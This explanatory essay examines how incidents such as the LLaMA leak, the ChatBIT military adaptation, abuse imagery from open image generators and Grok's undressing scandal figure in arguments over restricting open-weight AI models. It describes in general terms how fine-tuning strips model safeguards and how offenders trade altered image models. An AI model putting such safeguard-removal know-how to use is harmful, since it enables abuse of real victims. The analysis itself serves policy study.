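# How AI incidents are used in arguments for and against restricting open-weight models

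## Open weights, incidents and the restrictions under debate

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner. Customers use it through a service, so the developer can monitor their use and withdraw access. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish weights, as does Mistral in France. Meta and Nvidia in the United States publish them for some models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American laboratories, keep the weights of their strongest models private.

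Governments, companies and researchers have argued for years over whether the law should limit the publication of model weights, and much of the argument is about particular events. When a company reports a break-in, or an army's researchers turn out to have adapted an American model, someone soon cites the event as a reason to restrict open-weight models or to leave them alone.

### What publication changes

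Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to its input. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Someone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that made it.

Releasing a model's weights is less than open source in the usual sense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases that developers describe as open leave out the training data or the full code. A user can therefore alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Many releases also carry custom licences. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, mentions limits on commercial use, redistribution and training a competing model. But a developer who cannot see who is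 running the model has little chance of enforcing these limits.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But Özcan and colleagues, who want tighter conditions on release, describe the technical facts in much the same way.

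A user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests, by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. People call the result an uncensored model. Fine-tuning is cheap, and Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident while tuning a model for a harmless purpose, often without standard tests detecting it. Closed models have a version of this problem, since some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but those developers can still close a customer's account.

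Developers of open-weight models also lose most of their ability to monitor use. They cannot observe people who run the model on a home computer or on general-purpose machines rented from a cloud company. Specialised hosting services do know which model each customer is running, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers and hosts could agree on some checks. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when the model is open-weight.

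Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A developer can ask distribution sites to remove the weights, which would stop new downloads from those sites, but people who already have copies can still use and share them.

Buytaert (2026), the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, firmly favours open weights but concedes in *Responsibility follows control* that this irreversibility is the strongest argument for restriction. Buytaert accepts that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. Irreversibility also limits how a developer can respond to an incident. If a customer misuses a closed model, the developer can cut off the account and tighten the safeguards for everyone else, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has already released the weights and can apply the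 lesson only to the next release.

Özcan and colleagues conclude that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. This seems right about timing, but it doesn't justify restricting a model without separate evidence that the model is dangerous, since even a harmless model can't be recalled after release. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made mass-casualty harm much easier, but thought it was only a matter of time.

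### What users get from it

Companies use open-weight models largely because they cost less. More American firms are adopting Chinese ones because they are cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and perform well enough, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026). Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks usage, the three most used models in October 2026 were all Chinese.

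Privacy is the other practical attraction. A bank or hospital that runs the model on its own machines does not have to send its records to anyone. The news and data company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen to its own standards and keeps it entirely inside its own infrastructure. Cooley warns that users who do this become responsible for securing and supervising the system, and may have no supplier to share the costs if the output causes harm.

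Researchers need weights for much of their work on how models function and fail. They also need models to remain available, because closed developers regularly retire old versions, and then nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Kapoor and colleagues give the further example of a study that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce. To find out where a model's biases came from, however, a researcher needs the training data as well as the weights.

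Published weights let small firms build products without paying a large laboratory, which helps keep the applications market open. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they do much to reduce concentration among chip makers and data centre owners. Still, competition is why opponents of restriction so often allege regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern.

Kitson (2026) reported in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that an American export restriction forced a two-week halt at Anthropic in mid-2026. A firm that holds a copy of a model's weights can keep running the model through such an interruption because it doesn't depend on the supplier.

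### Marginal risk

Criminals had tools before any given model came out, and they will have others if its developer keeps it private. The useful quantity is therefore the difference that publication makes. Kapoor and colleagues are the origin of the idea as this debate uses it, and they call it marginal risk: the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Put as a subtraction:

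marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm with the alternatives already available

An example with invented numbers shows how much marginal risk can differ from a count of incidents. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 company networks a year with existing tools. A developer then publishes a capable open-weight model, which raises the next year's total to 1,050. Investigators trace 300 of those break-ins to the model, and newspapers report 300 incidents. The marginal risk is 50 break-ins, because the criminals would have carried out the other 250 with other tools.

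Now change the comparison. Had the developer sold the same model as a closed service, some criminals would have got past its safeguards; say the total would have been 1,020. Against that baseline, publishing the weights accounts for 30 break-ins. Or suppose that defenders use the published model to find and repair weak points, and so prevent 80 break-ins of the older kind. The total falls to 970, which is 30 fewer than with no release at all, and the investigators still have their 300 cases. (A closed service might have helped the defenders too, in which case its figure of 1,020 would also have to come down.)

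Estimates of the marginal risk of open weights therefore depend heavily on how well closed models resist misuse. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. It also put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The baseline keeps changing, so estimates of marginal risk quickly become outdated.

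To estimate the marginal risk of open models, Kapoor and colleagues ask the analyst to identify the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the defences that exist without them, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could tune open image models to a particular person's likeness and real cases had already done clear harm.

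The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for them with an open model, so it is of little use for judging the models of 2026. The method of assessing marginal risk has held up better. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also weighed marginal risk against the benefits of openness in a report. According to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, the agency recommended collecting evidence for now and keeping the option to restrict certain powerful models later. That evidence has been slow to come, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing Kapoor and colleagues, still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

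Even a good estimate wouldn't settle whether to publish, because the framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits and covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### The restrictions on the table

People who call for restricting open models may mean any of half a dozen measures, and an incident that supports one can be irrelevant to another.

- A government can ban domestic firms from using certain models, or discourage them. American officials once considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026); by November 2026, AsiaOne reports, they were discussing a milder duty to disclose the use.
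- Sanctions fall on the developer. In June 2026 Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, and that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.
- Export controls limit what foreigners can obtain. The rules in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, which may slow the training of future models but leaves published ones where they are.
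- Mandatory pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer publishes it or offers it as a service. OpenAI asked Congress for such a rule in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would let the government block models it finds dangerous.
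- Rules for hosting platforms would apply to sites such as Hugging Face. Buytaert would make them answer for showing where a model came from and for the integrity of the files.
- Criminal law can go after particular tools, for instance a model that someone has tuned to make sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a laptop, but called a crackdown on the distribution of the specially tuned ones feasible and warranted.

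Of these, only pre-release testing directly checks the decision to publish. The American government currently has no such check for open weights. Its review scheme is voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it covers closed models but not open ones. Most of the other measures apply to people and firms after a model has been released. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* judged that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would presumably bind a company like Airbnb, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. It would do very little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model, so a crime committed with an open-weight model is weak evidence for a ban on business use. The better arguments for that ban concern hidden weaknesses in the models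 and dependence on a rival power, and they need different evidence.

### Harms, demonstrations and releases

People also use the word "incident" loosely. Sometimes it means that somebody suffered harm, as in the cases of sexual imagery that Kapoor and colleagues cite. Sometimes it means that researchers got a model to do something alarming in a laboratory, and sometimes only that a company has released a capable model.

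Kimi K3 shows how easily these are confused. On July 20, 2026, Axios reported that the model's launch had revived efforts inside the US government to ban Chinese open models. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and Lawfare gave July 27 as the planned date. The launch of a good, cheap model had set off the dispute, and the harm was still a forecast. Three days after the Axios report, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation of the model's abilities in cyberattack and defence, and found them significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This test result bears on what an attacker could do with the model, but does not show whether any attacker had tried.

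Test results and releases are evidence, and because the release of open weights can't be reversed, they may be the only evidence that comes in time. But the term "AI incident" applies only to an actual event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or a security breach, not to a forecast, however alarming.

A real incident can still mislead, because the proposals that follow it are usually much broader than the event. In July 2026, after a hack by OpenAI's own models, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models in general (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Open-weight models vary widely. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. When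 an open-weight model is used in a crime, the outcome may have depended on something all such models share, such as the impossibility of recalling them, or on that one model's abilities, or on a victim who had left a password exposed. Whether the incident supports restricting open weights in general depends on whether keeping the weights private would have changed the outcome, and whether the same reason applies to the other models.

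## Meta's Llama: the 2023 leak and the Chinese military papers of 2024

Two of the earliest incidents in the dispute concern Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta announced the first model, then written LLaMA, in February 2023. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta let only those it approved download them. Within days somebody had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single company controls.

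Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) traced the leak to the anonymous forum 4chan and repeated Vice's remark that it was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue its open research.

### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023). They argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They considered LLaMA significantly more sophisticated than anything the public could previously download, and thought that, at least for the time being, companies could respond to abuse better with centralised models than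 with open ones.

The senators conceded that researchers can do things with a full model that they can't easily do with a closed one, and that concentrating expertise in a few firms could entrench those firms.

The senators offered little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. They noted that people had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and that Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it, then taken Alpaca down after it gave false and troubling answers. They also described a test in which ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. But a fraudster can write such a note unaided in a couple of minutes, so the concern must be how many notes a model could produce. On that point, the senators said only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting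 the model.

The worse harms in the letter came from other systems. People had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of real women, and ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and financial fraud. On the senators' own evidence, the closed language model had a worse record than LLaMA, but this doesn't show that LLaMA was safer, because ChatGPT had far more users and LLaMA had leaked only three months earlier.

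The leak is also an odd argument against open release, because Meta had shared the weights only with vetted researchers. One careless or disloyal recipient was enough to make them public. The incident is decent evidence against relying on this kind of restricted sharing for a model that would be dangerous in public hands. The senators touched on this in one of their nine questions, when they asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers use the model there.

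The senators proposed no ban, but some supporters of open models took their letter as a threat. In *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, called it a "nasty gram" and part of a politics of intimidation. Meta didn't change course. Later that month VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a commercial version, and in July Meta published the weights of Llama 2.

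Evidence of later criminal use is tentative. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, says that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials, but Meta released that model deliberately; it was not the leaked one. A lack of known crimes involving the leaked copy wouldn't prove much either, because Meta had no way to monitor the people running it.

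### ChatBIT

The second case became public on November 1, 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The article described a paper from June of that year in which six Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. Some of the researchers worked at institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions.

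The base model had 13 billion parameters. By the time of the Reuters story Meta had published one with 405 billion.

It is less clear which 13-billion-parameter model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was Llama 2 and that Meta released it in February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also named Llama 2 but described the first Llama's research paper and its training corpus of one trillion tokens, or word fragments. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* calls the model Llama 1, which seems more likely. If that's right, the 2023 leak may have had a military consequence after all. Meta was unlikely to approve the Academy of Military Science as a recipient, though it might have approved co-authors at Chinese universities. Neither Cheung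 nor Reuters traced how the researchers got the files.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models, and wondered what it could achieve. The comparison is a bit unfair because Meta had already trained Llama on a trillion tokens before the Chinese team fine-tuned it, and fine-tuning normally takes only a small fraction of that data. Starting from someone else's weights is attractive because it avoids the expense of the initial training.

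The performance claim deserves more suspicion. Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but that the researchers didn't explain how they defined performance. Cheung identified the rival as Vicuna-13B, itself an adapted Llama, and the 90% figure as a claim about Vicuna. So the researchers had found that a Llama tuned on military dialogue beat a general-purpose Llama on military questions. In one example, Vicuna answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory incorrectly and ChatBIT answered it correctly. Fine-tuning should produce this kind of improvement, and the result is very weak evidence of how close ChatBIT came to GPT-4.

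The researchers also didn't say whether anyone had put the tool into service. They listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future. Reuters couldn't confirm ChatBIT's capabilities.

Cheung's survey of other papers is better evidence that Chinese military researchers were interested in Llama generally. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made the split-second adjustments. In their simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied Llama 2 for simulated forces in military exercises. These were studies and simulations, but they came from several institutions and used weights that Meta had published on purpose.

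Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules against military applications. Meta had few means of enforcing those rules. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the company also called the role of "a single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, given China's own investment and how quickly Chinese companies were releasing open models. Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence contractors were adapting Llama for military work with its approval.

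### Whether China needed Llama

Meta had an interest in calling its model irrelevant, but people with quite different views of open weights agreed that ChatBIT itself was not alarming. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) judged Llama 13B "not particularly powerful" and noted that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled the much newer and larger Llama 3 70B on most benchmarks. Just Security pointed out that some Chinese models ranked among the world's top ten in a popular comparison.

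Those comparisons describe late 2024, and the ChatBIT team must have picked its base model before June. NTIA wrote in July 2024 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, presumably including China. Llama may well have been the best free option when the work began. Even so, the published test against Vicuna can't show that ChatBIT could do anything a tool built on a Chinese model couldn't. Using Llama probably saved its developers time and money. By November, a Chinese team starting afresh would have had better domestic models available.

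The Foundation for American Innovation still thought Meta would be making "a grave mistake" if it kept publishing ever more capable models, since one release could let China catch up with the leaders overnight. ChatBIT supports only part of this forecast. It shows that Chinese military researchers will use American weights when they find them useful, and that a licence won't stop them. Whether they would gain anything important from a future release depends on how far ahead of Chinese models it is.

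### What Congress made of it

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the Reuters story in support of the ENFORCE Act, a bill on export controls for AI, which he said was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands." The Foundation for American Innovation, a supporter, described the bill as authority to control models that make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to develop, while Just Security, an opponent, warned that it could effectively stop American developers from publishing weights at all. ChatBIT is hardly relevant to the narrower description, since a question-answering tool with 13 billion parameters falls far short of that threshold, but it is at least an example of what the bill would try to prevent under the broader one.

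The claims also became stronger as politicians repeated them. *Moolenaar* (2024), a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described ChatBIT as a platform supporting the PLA with real-time intelligence and decision-making. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said China was using American innovation "to tip the global balance of power." Reuters had not established that ChatBIT was deployed or that it had any such effect. The Foundation for American Innovation, which was sceptical of restrictions, made the same mistake when it wrote that the PLA already had a Llama-based model "deployed."

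In April 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. Wynn-Williams (2025) testified that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies from 2015, and that one could draw "a straight line" from those briefings to China's military use of Llama. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) took this as a reference to the Reuters story. Her written testimony doesn't explain how the briefings would have led to the military use, and researchers could download Llama without a briefing from Meta. If the briefings happened as she described, they are a reason to criticize Meta's conduct in China, and would be just as serious if Meta had never released a model. Meta disputed her account.

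By April 2026 Moolenaar was investigating the risks of Chinese models coming into the United States, an inquiry announced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

### NTIA's case for waiting

NTIA had considered this kind of military use before Reuters reported it. President Biden had requested a study of open weights in an October 2023 executive order, and the agency published its findings in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. Its analysis focused on marginal risk. In addition to the usual comparison with closed models and older technology, NTIA required that the risk exceed that from weights already in circulation.

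That condition makes ChatBIT a weak reason for a ban. No rule adopted in 2024 could withdraw Llama 13B from circulation, so the case was relevant to policy only as an indication of what armies might do with later models.

NTIA took seriously the prospect of a foreign military starting from an American open model, which could let it skip some of the spending on chips that US export controls aim to make difficult. But the agency called the marginal effect on military research "unknown," and was equally uncertain how using American models compared with what a country could develop for itself. It also noted OpenAI's report that state-linked groups had used ChatGPT for cyber operations, which suggested that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available. ChatBIT later became a named example of military use, but that example did not include a comparison with what China could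 have developed for itself.

NTIA advised against restriction "at this time" because it found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would hamper safety research and could push investment abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing similar models. Prohibiting releases would also cut off much of the evidence needed to decide whether a prohibition was justified. This last argument is somewhat uncomfortable, since it means learning about a danger partly by releasing the models that pose it, but NTIA had a partial answer. Closed models usually acquire an ability first, so by testing them the government can see what open models will probably be able to do months or years later. It can use that interval, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway," to act.

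NTIA wanted evidence that the marginal risks of a class of models substantially outweighed the marginal benefits before it would change its position. It proposed that agencies choose measurable warning signs for each risk and set thresholds in advance. In its example of a lone attacker building a weapon, the measures were how much training the attacker would need with a model's help and how hard the materials were to get.

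- If the attacker still needed a specialised doctorate and suppliers had to track purchases, the government would do nothing.
- If a master's degree was enough and the materials carried no legal restrictions, it would consider restricting either the relevant models or the materials.
- If an average adult could do it even though the materials were heavily regulated, the remaining option was to restrict the models, closed ones included.

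NTIA offered these as examples and left specialists to set the actual thresholds. It gave no example for foreign military use, so it was unclear how many models like ChatBIT, or how capable a model, would have justified a restriction. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and that evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after its release.

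President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, favoured openness more than NTIA had. It treated the decision to publish as the developer's and told agencies to encourage open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, testified on the plan at a Senate hearing that September (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). The voluntary review scheme of 2026 still did not cover open models. Meta had become more cautious without any law requiring it. About a year after Zuckerberg published his essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", the company indicated that it would be more "careful" about open releases (Jiang, *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead*).

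## Open image generators and child sexual abuse material

Offenders have used downloadable image generators to make sexual abuse images of children, including new images of real victims. No other case links openness so directly to actual harm. The dispute over Llama, by comparison, was mostly about what somebody might do with a model.

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, generates pictures from written descriptions. It was free to download and could run on a home computer, whereas Midjourney kept its image generator on its own servers. Milmo (2023), in *Paedophiles using open source AI to create child sexual abuse content*, reported an early warning from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. The charity said offenders on online forums were already discussing how to use freely available models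 to make images of known victims and celebrity children.

### Why offenders prefer models they can download

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes "open-source" systems, its term for models that anyone can download and modify, as the "tool of choice" for these offenders. Offenders value the lack of monitoring, the lack of reliable refusals and the freedom to modify the model in private, all of which usually follow from publishing a model.

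The charity's analysts saw members of dark web forums warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's image tool, Grok Imagine. The members feared that the operator would keep records and that users could be traced. Some forums banned members who tried to use such services.

Offenders tell each other that they distrust closed image generators. This is unusually good evidence of marginal risk, because they have little reason to mislead each other, and analysts normally have to guess what criminals would have done if a model had stayed closed. However, the evidence covers only communities that care a great deal about anonymity, so it is of little use for understanding other cases, such as a schoolboy who uses a "nudify" app on a classmate's photograph.

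The offenders want to run the model themselves, which they can do only if somebody has published or leaked the weights. They would distrust even an open-weight model if it ran on a company's servers, so the distinction they draw is not quite the one between open and closed models.

Because people can modify models privately, a trade in altered models has developed. The Internet Watch Foundation examined one dark web forum in December 2025 and found 202 available, some of them built to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Survivors whose pictures have circulated for years can now be depicted in new images of abuse that never took place, and they have no way to stop this.

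### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The charity's first large count came from a single dark web forum. According to a summary by the World Childhood Foundation, users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month of 2023, and analysts selected 11,108 of them for assessment. *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* (Munoz Aroca, 2023) reports that 2,978 of the assessed images depicted child sexual abuse and broke British law, and that 2,562 of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real abuse images. The illegal images made up about 27% of those assessed, but this isn't an estimate for AI images in general, because the sample came from a forum for offenders.

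The 2023 forum count and the later annual totals come from different kinds of sample, so they do not form a single trend. In the six months to September 2024, members of the public made 78% of the reports that the charity confirmed, and almost all of the material was on the open web, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *More people exposed to AI child sexual abuse images and videos* (2024).

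In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. 65% of the AI-generated videos were in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

The total had grown much less, by 14%, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Together these figures imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 4,586 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) then reported a rise to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, from 4,512 in all of 2025 (slightly fewer than the earlier figures imply).

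These counts include only what analysts saw, so they probably understate the problem. Much of the material is stored on private devices or passes through encrypted networks. Analysts also have to recognise an image as artificial, sometimes from visible mistakes and sometimes because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. As the images improve, some convincing ones of unknown children will presumably be mistaken for photographs. However, a rise in the count can partly reflect more reporting by the public.

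The larger weakness for the argument about open weights is that the totals aren't broken down by model, so nobody can say how many of the 3,443 videos came from a model the offender had downloaded. The link to open models rests on what analysts read in the forums and on the altered models they found there. This evidence is enough to establish that the harm is real and substantial, but not to measure it.

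### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023 the dispute over how people used image generators widened to include the data developers had trained them on. Stable Diffusion's developers had used LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned images from a non-profit called LAION. The dataset is a list of links to images elsewhere on the internet and doesn't contain the images themselves, as Gizmodo explains.

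*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report from the Stanford Internet Observatory, found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an AI training dataset. The search mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. It found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside organisations helped to confirm at least 1,008. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the search covered only a subset of the files. Fingerprint matching also misses uncatalogued images, so the true number was almost certainly higher.

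Even so, 1,008 images in five billion is about one in five million. It seems unlikely that so few images account for most of what offenders have been able to do with Stable Diffusion. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that a model which has learned about children and about sexual activity from separate images can combine the two unless effective safeguards prevent it. Removing the known abuse images is right for the victims' sake, and the law requires it, but it leaves most of the danger in place. To reduce the danger through the training data, a developer would have to filter out sexual images much more broadly.

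LAION took the dataset offline. It came back in 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024).

The clean-up did not change models that developers had already trained. In his report, Thiel singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5 as especially prone to producing abuse images and said its distribution should stop, according to The Decoder. He also told the press that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download" (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024 the company Runway removed version 1.5 from its original page on Hugging Face. Other people's copies remained, and nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the removal can have had little effect on existing users, though it may have made the model slightly harder for newcomers to get.

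### A law against particular tools

Britain already prohibited AI-generated abuse images, but not the altered models that offenders used to make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating ..." such images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

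A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence applies to a closed website built for this purpose as much as to a file of weights. It depends on the tool's purpose, regardless of whether the weights are public.

People have a defence if they received such a tool without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Criminal investigators, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom have further defences. A hosting company that unknowingly stores such a tool commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly on learning what it is. A site like Hugging Face therefore has a reason to act on reports, but no duty under this section to inspect every upload.

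A Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. It describes people training off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery, or on the likeness of one child, and selling the results. The original developer of an image generator has usually done none of this, and most people who download a general model don't intend to, so a ban on open weights would have affected many people who had nothing to do with the crime.

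However, the section itself doesn't use the word "optimise". A court will have to decide what "made or adapted for use" covers. A model tuned on pictures of a victim is an easy case, but it is much harder to decide about a general model that somebody has altered to produce adult pornography and that happens to produce abuse images too.

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but the offence did not take effect then. Ministers have to set a starting date for most of the Act's provisions, and on August 25 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective. Press reports in October described adapting a model in this way as already illegal, but they may have confused the Act's passing with its commencement. Even if the offence is now in force, there has been too little time to judge whether it works. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying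 purported intimate image generators* (2026), published that October, covers parallel offences for tools that make fake intimate images.

Other jurisdictions were behind Britain when the Internet Watch Foundation reviewed them in March 2026. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to produce abuse material. The United States had no federal law expressly banning such tools, though prosecutors could charge people for producing the images. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in May 2025, would extend the liability of platforms that host or promote abuse material. One federal district court had ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. If higher courts agree, an American version of the British possession offence could be hard to defend.

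### Grok and the closed alternative

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that the service will refuse to make abusive images. In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to digitally undress real women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The image tool was a closed service, and xAI could have blocked these requests from the start. Ofcom opened an investigation. X first limited the tool to paying users and then announced further restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

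That month the Internet Watch Foundation also said it had found sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. This appears to conflict with its report two months later that such communities avoid hosted tools. Presumably some offenders are less careful than others, or Grok's safeguards were so weak that offenders briefly accepted the risk of being traced.

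The comparison between open and closed models depends on how the closed service is run. A badly guarded service attached to a large social network can give many more people the ability to make such images than a model they have to download and set up. But X could change Grok for all its users within days of the scandal, while nobody could change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people had already downloaded.

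### Control of releases, or narrow law and cleaner data

The case for controlling releases is stronger here than in either of the Llama incidents, because the harm is severe, it has already happened, and many of the people responsible have explained why a closed service wouldn't suit them. Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, based on related evidence about sexual images of adults.

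The video figures count against the objection that controls on new models would achieve nothing because the old ones are already everywhere. Offenders could not have made thousands of realistic full-motion videos with the image models of 2022, so they must have obtained newer tools by 2025. If many of those tools were open-weight models, which the charity's account of offenders' preferences makes likely, then releasing such models after 2022 made the problem worse.

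Checking image and video models before release is the control that fits this evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation wants companies to evaluate and safeguard models before releasing them (ESCB, 2026). British law used to make such testing difficult, because a tester who tried to produce illegal images would be committing a crime. According to the factsheet, the new Act lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to hold these tools for testing.

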